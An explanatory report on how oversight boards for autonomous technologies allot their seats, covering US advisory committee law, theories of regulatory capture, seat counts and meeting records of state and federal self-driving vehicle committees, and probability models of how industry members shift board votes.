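# How technical oversight boards for autonomous technologies divide their seats

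## What oversight boards do and why their membership matters

An oversight board is a group of people whom a government or a company appoints to advise on, approve, test or investigate a technology. Such boards have overseen aircraft, medicines and nuclear power for decades, and self-driving vehicles, drones and advanced AI more recently. A typical board includes people such as an engineer from a manufacturer, a university researcher, a transport official, a state senator and sometimes a member of the public with no tie to the field. Arguments about these boards are very often about who sits on them. Critics say that a board with too many company people will go easy on the companies, and others reply that a board with too few will have no one who understands the technology.

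### Why governments ask outsiders

An advisory committee is an oversight board whose recommendations are not binding. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 US federal advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year, on subjects from vaccines to grain inspection. FACA, a 1972 law, requires most federal committees to keep a fair balance of viewpoints and work mostly in public. Governments set up advisory committees to get expertise they lack and to bring experts and affected parties together. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) adds that a committee gives officials a forum for controversial topics and reduces their workload. Providing expertise and airing disagreement call for different members. Companies in the field can claim a seat on both grounds, since they know the technology and will be subject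 to the rules.

The shortage of outside knowledge is worst in AI. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), and the developers of several of the largest no longer publish the training code, model size or training time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same gap for policymakers. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public.

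An official who wants to appoint someone with hands-on knowledge therefore has few candidates, and most of them work for an employer with a stake in the result. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, Stanford HAI found 62.75% in industry, 31.59% in academia and under 5% in government. Universities can widen the pool of experts outside the companies somewhat, since all of the growth in new AI PhDs since 2022 has gone to academia. But a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and independent researchers often lack the money and computing power to study such systems as closely as their makers can.

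### Four kinds of board

Boards differ in what they can do. An advisory board writes recommendations, and under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), federal officials make the final decision. Several US states have set up advisory committees for self-driving vehicles.

An approving board's members vote on whether a rule, licence or product can go ahead. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated US airlines, had this power over new carriers.

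Standard-setting boards write rules for an industry. Some publish technical standards that firms adopt voluntarily. Others are self-regulatory organisations, which an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a government agency. FINRA does this for US brokerage firms.

A testing or investigating board establishes facts. It may examine a product before release or work out why something failed, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does after crashes. The NTSB cannot order anyone to make changes, but regulators and manufacturers start from its account of a crash.

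How much influence a seat gives depends on what the board does. On an advising board, an engineer from a car manufacturer supplies facts and an opinion, and the officials who read the report know where the engineer works and can discount the advice accordingly. On an approving board, the engineer has a vote, which decides the matter when the other members split evenly. On a standard-setting board, the influence comes earlier and is harder to see, because a member who drafts a technical threshold can choose one that the employer's product already meets and a rival's doesn't. A further worry on a testing or investigating board is that the engineer may see competitors' confidential data and will have a say in which failures the published findings mention.

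This ranking depends on officials being able to judge the advice they get. If an agency has no engineers of its own, its advisory committee may in practice be writing the rule.

### Who sits in the seats

Five types of seat recur.

- An industry seat is one that the rules reserve for, or that in fact goes to, someone who works for companies in the overseen field or takes pay from them.
- An academic seat goes to a researcher at a university or research institution.
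- A public member neither works in the overseen field nor represents it.
- A legislator sits in a parliament, congress or state legislature, sometimes the same one that created the board.
- An ex officio member sits by virtue of another office, such as transport secretary, and leaves the board on leaving that office.

Every seat has an appointing authority, the person or body that names the member and can often remove them. Seat types can overlap. For example, a professor who consults for a carmaker fits an academic seat by job title and an industry seat by income.

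The label on a board seat may not reveal its holder's interests. Congress wrote the seats of the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines into law, and Stuessy and Marchsteiner reproduce the list. The commission has nine voting members, plus four federal health officials who serve ex officio without a vote. Three of the voting members are health professionals with expertise in childhood disease and vaccine reactions, at least two of them pediatricians. Three are attorneys, of whom one must have experience representing people injured by vaccines and another must have experience representing vaccine manufacturers. The second of these is the only voting seat reserved for an industry perspective. The remaining three members come from the general public, but at least two of them must be legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death, so they have as direct a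 stake in the commission's work as any other member.

### Speaking for a group, or for oneself

Whether a member serves as a representative or an expert matters more legally than which type of seat they hold. A representative speaks for a group, such as an industry or a trade union, while an expert gives a personal judgment. Under US federal law, an expert usually becomes a "special government employee", a temporary official who serves at most 130 days in a year, files a financial disclosure statement and must resolve conflicts of interest. A representative is not a government employee, and the Congressional Research Service explains that agencies do not review representatives for conflicts. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because everyone knows that a trade association's spokesperson is there to be partial.

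Problems arise when an agency appoints someone as a representative but treats their advice as impartial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that at least three agencies had long appointed most or all committee members as representatives, even when the agencies wanted advice on the government's behalf. Those members did not undergo conflict-of-interest review. A common excuse was that members represented a class of expertise. GAO recommended that the government's ethics office clarify that such a class is generally not a group anyone can represent, since biologists, for example, do not hold a common position simply because they are biologists.

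In *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments*, the ethics office's general counsel, Glynn (2005), then explained how to distinguish representatives from members who serve as experts. A member is probably a representative if outside groups largely chose the person, if the member can commit those groups to a position, or if the member regularly consults them about the committee's business. The word "representative" in a statute does not by itself determine a member's status. A law that calls for "a representative with expertise in natural sciences" from a university may require only that one member be an academic scientist, who would serve as an expert and be subject to the ethics rules. Glynn also told agencies never to label members as representatives to avoid those rules. Three years later, GAO reported that some agencies might still be misusing the label.

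### Expertise, independence and capture

People who argue about board membership tend to confuse expertise, independence and regulatory capture. Expertise is knowledge of the technology, regardless of who pays the person who has it. Members are independent if they don't receive money or instructions from an interested party and their career prospects don't depend on one. Regulatory capture describes the conduct of a public body rather than its individual members, and it occurs when the body's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it oversees.

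None of the three guarantees or rules out another. A company engineer can give evidence that is accurate and even damaging to the company. A board made up entirely of independent amateurs can be captured, because it has to take the industry's account of the technology on trust. The legal scholar James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) cites work on this form of capture, in which interest groups swamp an agency with complex material that it cannot review sceptically.

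The classic account of regulatory capture comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the rules then operate mainly for its benefit. This can happen even when regulators are neither confused nor ignorant. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The state can offer an industry subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer barriers to subsidies because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938.

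Stigler argued that democracies tolerate this because most voters have little reason to pay attention. Any one favour to an industry costs each voter too little to be worth the effort of finding out about it, while the industry stands to gain a great deal. Political parties need votes and money, and the industry can deliver both. His evidence included the limits that US states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (trucks competed poorly over distance) and where more of the roads had a good surface. Together, these variables accounted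 for about half of the variation. A second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave much weaker results, and most of its coefficients were not statistically significant.

Stigler argued that preaching to commissioners, or to the people who appoint them, was useless. A commission would change only when its political support changed and its members' rewards no longer depended on their services to the industry. If so, reallocating seats does little unless it also changes who backs the board and where its members work next. A chapter of the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* supports the point about later jobs, noting that regulators' skills are specific to one industry and that many of their best job prospects lie inside it.

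Kwak thinks self-interest only partly explains regulators' behavior. US financial regulators before the 2008 crisis often seem to have believed sincerely that deregulation served the public. The economist Willem Buiter said that central bankers had taken on the financial sector's outlook "as if by osmosis". Kwak calls this cultural capture and proposes three mechanisms: regulators trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. He supports these with laboratory work, including experiments in which participants treated members of their own group better even though the groups were arbitrary. He also has an anecdote from 2010, in which an employee of a bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive of the bank who had introduced himself, thinking the employee was on the new consumer protection bureau's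 team.

Membership matters more in Kwak's account than in Stigler's. The same board members meet for years, and financial disclosure forms don't reveal friendship or deference. A member with a different background can also influence colleagues in the other direction, by giving them someone else to identify with. The theory's weakness, as Kwak admits, is that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture determined an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe.

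AI has features that should make capture more likely on either account. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. This theoretical prediction is plausible, but it does not show that any particular AI board has been captured.

### What would show that membership changed an outcome

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss say they think people diagnose capture far too easily. They set three conditions for the diagnosis: a stated account of the public interest that others could disprove, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and intentional action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift. An industry's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because almost any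 rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board perhaps the closest American case to meeting their standard, but even there they are unsure about the evidence on intent and action.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. Changing how a board's seats are divided is a sensible remedy for weak capture, but a strongly captured board may need to be replaced.

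A claim that a board's membership affected its decision also needs some reason to think that different members would have decided the same question differently. Filling seats by lottery would be the ideal test. Short of that, a researcher could look for a law that changed the seat formula for reasons unrelated to any pending decision, or for similar boards that took up the same question with different members. Recusals, where a member withdraws from a matter because of a personal interest in it, offer another comparison if a fixed rule triggers them. Minutes and drafts also help if they show that one member's wording was adopted in the final text.

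Such cases are scarce because appointing authorities choose members on purpose. Agency heads make the final decision on who joins a federal advisory committee unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain. An agency head who already wants light rules for drones might appoint people from drone companies, receive a recommendation for light rules and adopt it. The committee's membership would then match the rule, but the rule might have been the same with no committee at all. The bias can also run the other way. An official set on strict rules may appoint company people to win their consent, and a naive comparison would then attribute the strict rules to the industry seats.

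Advisory committees have a second gap, between the advice and the decision, because officials can hear the advice and not follow it. Kwak gives an example from public consultation, where officials have the same freedom. In 2003 the US regulator of national banks proposed to shield those banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 letters. The great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The regulator made some changes but kept the core of the plan. New members could transform a committee's recommendations without changing the final rule, so a study that measures only recommendations cannot show whether membership changed the rule.

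## How self-driving vehicle committees divide their seats

Several US states specify in law every seat on their self-driving vehicle committees. North Carolina, Pennsylvania, New Hampshire and Kansas each created a committee by statute between 2017 and 2022. California's legislature considered a similar council in 2021, and the US Department of Transportation appointed a national committee in the last weeks of the Obama administration. The four state committees and the national one are advisory, as California's council would have been.

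### Counting the seats

The table counts each seat once, under the interest that the law names for it. The federal charter names no interests, so the table sorts that committee's appointees by their jobs. Industry means companies that make automated vehicles or would run them as a business, such as carmakers, software developers, ride-hailing firms and trucking fleets, along with their trade associations. Police seats are counted under the level of government that employs the officers, so a sheriff counts as local government and a highway patrol commander as a state agency. Public transit bodies count as local government. Insurers are listed under "other" because they neither make nor run the vehicles.

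| Committee | Total | Industry | Academics | Labour | Public or road users | Local government | Agencies | Legislators | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas (2022 law) | 28 | 8 (29%) | 0 | 2 (7%) | 2 (7%) | 4 (14%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (21%) | 0 |
| North Carolina (2017 law) | 18 | 3 (17%) | 1 (6%) | 0 | 0 | 5 (28%) | 5 (28%) | 4 (22%) | 0 |
| Pennsylvania (as amended in 2022) | 24 | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (13%) | 2 (8%) | 7 (29%) | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
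| New Hampshire (2019 law) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 (63%) | 3 (38%) | 0 |
| California SB 66 (never enacted) | 24 | open | open | open | open | open | 13 (54%) | 0 | 11 (46%) in an open pool |
| US Department of Transportation (2017 appointees) | 25 | 14 (56%) | 4 (16%) | 1 (4%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 0 | 0 | 1 (4%) |

The state figures come from the statutes printed in the Kansas Legislature's *Driverless-Capable Vehicles* (2023), the North Carolina General Assembly's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Committee* (2017), Justia's *Highly Automated Vehicle Advisory Committee* (2022) for Pennsylvania, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Autonomous Vehicle Advisory Commission* (2019). North Carolina's total is a minimum because the law requires "at least two" members from the autonomous vehicle industry. The federal row is based on the 25 names in Government Technology's *New Committee to Advise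 U.S. DOT on Autonomous Vehicle Policy*.

Several of these classifications are debatable. North Carolina's third industry seat belongs to trucking, and if fleets are considered only customers for the technology, industry has two of the 18 seats, or 11%. The same rule would exclude FedEx and the American Trucking Association from the federal count, reducing industry from 14 members to 12, just short of half. Keeping them and adding the insurer State Farm would raise it to 15. Industry was the largest group on the federal committee under any of these rules, but not always a majority.

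Two of the federal committee's three "public" members also arguably belong in other categories. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, ran a safety consultancy, and Henry Claypool directed policy at a university centre on disability and ageing. In Kansas, the chair of the State Corporation Commission, a state regulator, appoints two members, and the law doesn't specify whom they should represent. The table lists these two as agency seats, along with the state troopers' association seat, which could equally be classed as labour because the association is made up of employees.

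Pennsylvania's single academic seat is harder to classify. Its holder must represent an institution "engaged in developing highly automated vehicles", so the holder's university has a stake in the technology. Counting that seat as industry would bring the industry share to 21%.

California's SB 66 can't be coded properly because it guarantees no seat to any of the interests its "public members" might represent. The last version, which the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *California Council on the Future of Transportation* (2021) analyses, made the transport secretary chair and added 12 other officials and 11 public members, who could include a carmaker's employees. The bill lists ten interests that the 11 might represent, including insurers, unions, road users, a public research institution, vehicle manufacturers and automation developers. An earlier draft had guaranteed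 at least one seat to each of eleven interests. The amended text of 14 April 2021, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB66* (2021), replaced those guarantees with the pool of public members and a statement that the secretary should cover as many of the interests as possible.

Even allowing for those doubts, the state committees look quite unlike the federal one. Legislators, agencies and local governments together hold 54% of the seats in Pennsylvania, 57% in Kansas, 78% in North Carolina and all of them in New Hampshire. The only government members of the federal committee were two mayors. The difference is probably partly due to purpose. The federal department's officials attended without needing seats, while a state committee also brings together the highway patrol, the insurance regulator and the motor vehicle office.

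No state reserves more than one committee seat for universities, and none reserves a seat for a citizen who doesn't represent a particular group. Pennsylvania's seat for "drivers or consumers" comes closest.

A government can also hear from companies without giving them seats. Virginia's legislature set up a work group in 2025 to draft legislation on autonomous driving. Minutes of one meeting, published by the Commonwealth of Virginia, list eight legislators and three state officials as members. According to Heslinga's *Autonomous Driving Work Group* (2026), the law requires the group to include carmakers and labour representatives as stakeholders, but the minutes list none of them as members.

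### Kansas, clause by clause

Kansas has the largest committee of the six and the most detailed formula, with 24 clauses for 28 seats.

| Clauses | Seats | Who sits | Who appoints | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | Senators | Senate president (2), minority leader (1) | Legislators |
| 3–4 | 3 | Representatives | House speaker (2), minority leader (1) | Legislators |
| 5–7 | 3 | Director of vehicles, secretary of transportation, highway patrol superintendent, or their designees | Ex officio | Agencies |
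| 8 | 2 | Labour organisations | Governor | Labour |
| 9 | 2 | Not specified | Chair of the State Corporation Commission | Agencies (doubtful) |
| 10–11 | 2 | Cities and counties | Their associations | Local government |
| 12–15 | 4 | Light-duty vehicle makers, original equipment manufacturers, those manufacturers' trade association, heavy-duty vehicle makers | Governor | Industry |
| 16–19 | 4 | Developers of automated driving systems, their trade association, makers of the systems, ride-hailing companies | Governor | Industry |
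| 20 | 1 | Sheriffs | Their association | Local government |
| 21 | 1 | State troopers | Their association | Agencies (doubtful) |
| 22–23 | 2 | ABATE of Kansas (a motorcyclists' group), the foundation for traffic safety | The two groups | Public or road users |
| 24 | 1 | Public transit | Its association | Local government |

The eight industry seats may represent fewer than eight points of view because their categories overlap. A large carmaker could plausibly fill the seat for light-duty vehicle makers or the one for original equipment manufacturers, and a company that writes its own driving software might qualify as both a developer and a maker of automated driving systems. Heavy trucks and ride-hailing do bring separate concerns. The drafters divided the industry finely but reserved no seat for universities, although the chair of the Corporation Commission could give one of the two unspecified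 seats to a professor.

The governor appoints all eight industry members and both labour members. Kansas unions and trade associations therefore can't choose who fills the seats that represent them. Sheriffs, troopers, cities, counties, motorcyclists and transit agencies choose their own members.

Eight votes would be well short of a majority of 28, but the section of the law that creates the committee has no voting rule, quorum or minimum number of meetings. The committee meets when the chair calls it, so a chair who never called a meeting would matter more than any balance among the members. The chair is always a legislator. The speaker selects a House member in even years, and the Senate president selects a senator in odd years. Having a legislator as chair is simple enough for a committee that only advises, but it can run into constitutional limits where a board has executive power.

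The committee also came too late for the main decision. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2023) explains that the law that created it also opened Kansas roads to driverless vehicles, including ride-hailing networks that use them. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles allowed on Kansas roadways; Gatik begin operations* reports that Gatik, a self-driving delivery company, worked with Walmart and state officials to develop and propose the legislation. Industry therefore had its largest documented influence before the committee had any members. The Teamsters union fought the bill for months because it allowed vehicles with no human safety operator, according to CCJ's *Kansas opens state to autonomous trucks*. Labour thus got its two seats under a law that one of the biggest unions had opposed.

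### The people in the seats

North Carolina and Pennsylvania publish the membership lists of their self-driving vehicle committees, and in both states the lists differ from the membership set out in statute.

North Carolina had filled 16 of its committee's 18 seats in February 2026, and both Senate seats were awaiting appointments, according to the state Department of Transportation's *Committee Membership* (2026). All four legislative seats had been vacant the previous August. Senators were listed for the seats in 2018, but they may seldom have attended, since the attendance lists for January 2019 and February 2020 include House members but no senator. The committee's job is to recommend changes in the law, but for much of its existence it has lacked the members best placed to turn its recommendations into bills.

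Some members also only loosely match the seats they hold. The chief of the State Capitol Police, a state force, holds the seat for local law enforcement, and a county commissioner holds the seat for a rural planner. With the police chief counted as a state official, six of the 16 sitting members came from agencies, four from local government, three from industry and one from academia, and two were legislators.

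The industry seats have passed from individual companies to an association and an education group. An NCDOT list from August 2018 shows Thomas Moore of General Motors and Skip Yeakel of Volvo in the seats. The current holders are the director of government affairs at the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the executive director of Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, which promotes public understanding of the technology. Companies still attend meetings as guests, so the seats alone don't show industry's full presence. The August 2025 meeting had 13 members or their stand-ins and 28 guests, including two people from the robotaxi company Waymo and one each from May Mobility, Glydways and Perrone Robotics.

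The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) Advisory Committee* page lists 23 members for 24 seats. It gives their employers but not which seats they hold, so some of the matching here is guesswork. Two members are professors, Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon and Rory Cooper of the University of Pittsburgh, though the law reserves only one research seat. Cooper is known for work on wheelchairs and probably holds the seat for Pennsylvanians with disabilities. The members also include a Philadelphia streets official and the head of Allegheny County's government. The law has only one municipal seat, so the streets official may represent cyclists and pedestrians. If so, the empty seat is one of the four for industry.

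The remaining three company representatives are Aurora's head of government relations, Stack AV's director of state and local affairs, and Latitude AI's head of communications. None of them has an engineering job. North Carolina's committee is similar. The 2019 minutes list its GM member as working for a government affairs firm "on behalf of General Motors", and the trade association's current member also works in government affairs.

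Industry seats are a weaker source of expertise when lobbyists fill them. A lobbyist can take a technical question back to the company's engineers, which may be enough for a committee that mostly reviews traffic law. But the lobbyist then supplies the company's position more than independent technical judgment. On the Pennsylvania list, the most obviously relevant engineering expertise belongs to Rajkumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering. The federal committee's company members, by contrast, included the chief executives of General Motors and Waymo and the head of engineering at the parts maker Delphi.

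### What the committees did

North Carolina has the fullest record, because NCDOT has posted minutes online going back to the first meeting in March 2018. NCDOT's *Welcome Meeting Summary* (2018) reports that the transport secretary worried the state might not move fast enough or be ready for the technology. Members' questions included how North Carolina could help manufacturers advance it more quickly. They then split into working groups.

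The working groups reported back in January 2019. According to NCDOT's *Meeting Summary* (2019), the legislative group wanted the governor or the legislature to declare that the state was open for testing "without any uncertainty", and the committee asked for a declaration from both. The business group proposed a cap on liability for companies that tested within the rules. Moore, the GM representative, replied that the existing limits served GM well and didn't need changing. This exchange is a small piece of evidence against assuming that every pro-industry proposal comes from an industry seat. The minutes end with a plan to send the legislature a final report with all the recommendations, but the minutes of the next recorded meeting, a year later, don't mention it.

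At that meeting, in February 2020, Aurora gave a presentation and the members discussed safety equipment, testing and remote operation. NCDOT's *Meeting Summary* (2020) records a preference for "a path of permissiveness" over a list of required equipment. It also mentions draft legal language. One idea was that a vehicle exempt from federal equipment rules should be exempt from the state's too.

NCDOT's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle (FAV) Committee Meeting* (2025) lists three vehicle technology laws that the legislature passed in 2020, 2021 and 2022, alongside the two from 2017. The later laws covered delivery robots and low-speed driverless cargo vehicles. The first of the three passed five months after the committee's February 2020 meeting, but the available minutes don't connect any law to a committee recommendation, and legislators could have heard the same ideas directly from the companies.

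Support for the industry also came from outside it. In November 2022 the committee listed what the state should invest in over the next two years, including promoting North Carolina's "openness to industry". NCDOT's *Meeting Summary* (2022) names Kevin Lacy, an NCDOT engineer, as its champion. When state officials and company members want much the same thing, moving a seat or two from one group to the other may not change the advice.

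The committee then became less active. The law requires at least four meetings a year, but the February 2020 slides list only three earlier meetings of the full committee, the last in January 2019. That list may be out of date, because it repeats one from a year before. In early 2024 officials paused the state's strategic plan for the technology. NCDOT's *Meeting Summary* (2024), from that December, explains that a 2016 roadmap had called for an oversight structure and a programme manager straight away. The state had not set up such a structure and had hired its first dedicated lead only in October 2024.

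At a meeting in August 2025, eight years after the law that created the committee, members answered the question "Who are we?" on a worksheet. NCDOT's *Meeting Summary* (2025) calls the meeting a reset. The committee had no budget of its own, and an annual report was still under consideration. Members added safety to a consultant's draft statement of purpose, which had listed innovation, infrastructure, regulation and public interest.

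At the same meeting, Debbie Smith, Charlotte's transport director, worried that policymakers were leaving cities out. Smith holds Charlotte's seat on the committee, but the 2017 law that created the seat also barred cities from regulating the vehicles, according to WFAE's *Waymo self-driving cars are headed to Charlotte* (2026). The city can therefore advise the state on the rules but can't make its own.

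The federal committee had far more prominent members but lasted a much shorter time. The U.S. Department of Transportation first looked for 15 people, according to Lucia (2016) in *U.S. DOT Launches New Automated Transportation Technology Advisory Committee*, and ended up with 25. The department's *ACAT Charter*, which took effect on 20 December 2016, called for a membership "fairly balanced" among the affected interests, but also required experience with new technology, business development and strategic planning. The experience requirement favours company executives and may help explain why so many got seats.

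The committee met once, on 16 January 2017, four days before the change of president. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Record of Meeting* (2017) shows a morning of introductions. John Krafcik of Waymo wanted a flexible, voluntary national framework, and Amazon's representative wanted uniform federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. Keller Rinaudo, who ran the drone delivery company Zipline, asked for less attention to incremental safety improvements and more to the broad benefits of automation. Missy Cummings, a Duke University engineer, thought the main problem was how to test systems that contain AI. Ed Wytkind, from the union federation AFL-CIO, raised job losses. The sides weren't always predictable. The mayor of Los Angeles, for example, said that government should have a "light touch" early on.

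The committee adopted no recommendations and did not meet again after planning a safety subgroup. The new administration left it inactive and then ended it without telling most of the members who spoke to The Verge, according to Engadget's *US government quietly kills autonomous vehicle committee* (2019). A spokesperson cited travel costs, and according to the official entry, the department could consult widely by other means. Cummings called the decision "egregious" and said that the committee had been, if anything, "pro industry". Of the six committees, this one had the largest share of industry members, and there is no sign that it changed any policy. The department's control over whether the committee met mattered more than who its members were.

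Pennsylvania's law does the most to keep a committee going. It requires three meetings a year and public minutes, and the governor can replace an appointee who misses three meetings in a row without good cause. If the governor leaves a seat empty for 120 days, the leaders of the two legislative chambers take turns filling it. The transport department must publish an annual account of the committee's activities. A 2022 amendment, passed when the committee was four years old, also requires the committee to send the legislature a yearly report on how the vehicles affect jobs, the economy and people with disabilities, with the first due by about January 2025. The law lets the committee evaluate crashes in which the automated vehicle's operator was at fault, but only from summaries that the department prepares.

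A web search found no annual report, minutes or membership list for the Kansas committee, although four reports were due between July 2023 and July 2026. The fifth is due on 1 July 2027, the day the provisions that created the committee expire. New Hampshire's commission has had to report every 1 November under a 2019 state law, but a search found no reports or minutes from it either. Both laws require the reports to go to state officials, so copies may exist offline, and the committees may have met. The searches give no basis for crediting either committee with any change in the law.

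California never appointed a council. According to LegiScan's *California Council on the Future of Transportation* (2021), SB 66 passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and had no registered opposition when the Assembly's transport committee considered it, but died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 26 August 2021. Bills for similar bodies had stalled in appropriations committees in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Meanwhile, the state transport agency (CalSTA) had begun to form its own advisory group. In its analysis, the Assembly committee complained that the agency had no public website for this work and that it was "unclear who CalSTA is consulting".

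## How the mix of seats changes a decision

The self-driving vehicle committees made almost no decisions that can be traced to a particular member. Mathematical models of voting and advice give some idea of how changing the mix of seats could affect a decision, but each model holds only under assumptions that real boards often don't meet.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote beats one person's judgment. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Every member picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia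 of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. For an odd number of members n, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where the sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. If each member is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the majority is right about 73% of the time in a group of nine, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. If p is below one half, a larger group's majority is right less often.

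Board members differ in how often they are right, so adding members can make a board's decisions less accurate. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority decision 90% of the time. Adding two members who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 87%, but adding two who are right 70% of the time raises it to 91%. The new members lower the board's average accuracy, but their votes can also help overrule experts who are wrong.

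### A nine-member board

Take an approving board of nine that needs five votes to reject a system. Each member judges correctly with probability 0.6. The chance that it rejects an unsafe system is the sum of the chances of five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes:

126 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴ + 84 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4³ + 36 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4² + 9 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4 + 0.6⁹ = 0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733.

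Now give three of the seats to industry members who always vote to approve. The board still needs five votes to reject, so at least five of the other six must get it right:

6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 + 0.6⁶ = 0.1866 + 0.0467 = 0.2333.

Suppose the three also share what they know, and this lifts the other six from 0.6 to 0.8:

6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ = 0.393 + 0.262 = 0.655.

That is still below the original 73%. The six would have to be right about 83% of the time to make up for the three fixed votes. Finally, let the three inform the board without voting, as industry members do on drug committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and require four of the six remaining votes to reject:

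15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ = 0.246 + 0.393 + 0.262 = 0.901.

Replacing the probability of a correct vote with that of a mistaken one (0.4 or 0.2) in the same sums gives the chance that the board wrongly rejects a safe system. With three uninformative industry votes, for example, this chance is 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 + 0.4⁶ = 0.041, so the board approves 96% of safe systems.

| Board | Votes needed to reject | Rejects an unsafe system | Approves a safe system |
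|---|---|---|---|
| Nine members, each right 60% of the time | 5 of 9 | 73% | 73% |
| Three always approve, six right 60% | 5 of 9 | 23% | 96% |
| Three always approve but inform the six, who are right 80% | 5 of 9 | 66% | 99.8% |
| Three inform without voting, six right 80% | 4 of 6 | 90% | 98% |
| Three leave the board, six right 60% | 4 of 6 | 54% | 82% |

In the last row, the board loses the industry members' knowledge as well as their votes. This board is much better at catching unsafe systems than the one with three uninformative industry votes, but worse than the original nine. Removing the votes is therefore only part of the benefit of a non-voting seat, and the rest depends on the board still receiving the industry members' information.

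Counting only the unsafe systems a board approves also makes the industry votes seem worse than they may be. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems are unsafe. The original board approves 27 unsafe systems and blocks 240 safe ones. The board with three well-informed industry voters approves 34 unsafe systems and blocks about one safe one. The original board is preferable only if approving an unsafe system is at least about 30 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That ratio seems too high for a delivery robot, but a system that could kill thousands of people may well warrant a higher one. The non-voting arrangement does better than the original board on both counts, approving 10 unsafe systems and blocking 15 safe ones.

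The comparison depends on the assumption that industry members always vote to approve. If each of them voted to reject an unsafe system just 11% of the time, independently of the others, the board with industry voters would catch as many unsafe systems as the original board. Voting records from drug and grant panels are some of the better evidence on how strongly real members lean.

The rule for ties can also matter as much as a seat, so a law that specifies who sits on a board but not what happens in a tie is incomplete. In the non-voting arrangement, a three–three tie approves the system because rejection needs four votes. If approval needed four votes instead, the six voting members would stop 98% of unsafe systems but approve only 90% of safe ones.

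### Shared evidence and deference

These calculations assume that the six members err independently and that the industry members tell them the truth. The first assumption becomes doubtful once the three industry members start teaching the six, because all six then rely on the same source.

Suppose the company's evidence is sound 75% of the time, and every member who reads it then judges correctly. The other 25% of the time it is misleading, and each member has only a 20% chance of judging correctly. Each member is still right 80% of the time on average (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2), but the six now reject an unsafe system only 75% of the time, down from 90%. Adding more members who read the same evidence would barely help, because the majority would still usually be wrong when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this limit for large groups in general.

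Secret ballots stop members from copying each other's votes, but members who read the same misleading test report will still tend to make the same mistake. A second source of evidence, such as an outside laboratory, would help the board more than adding members who read the same report.

Herding is a separate problem. In one model from the jury literature, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the other eight members of the original board of nine each copy the leader half the time and otherwise judge independently. If the leader is right, each of the eight is right with probability 0.8, and the majority is right 99% of the time. If the leader is wrong, each is right with probability only 0.3, and the majority is right just 6% of the time. Since the leader is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 62% of the time overall, barely better than the leader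 alone. Given Kwak's point about deference to status, the leader on a board with one famous engineer and eight generalists might be the engineer.

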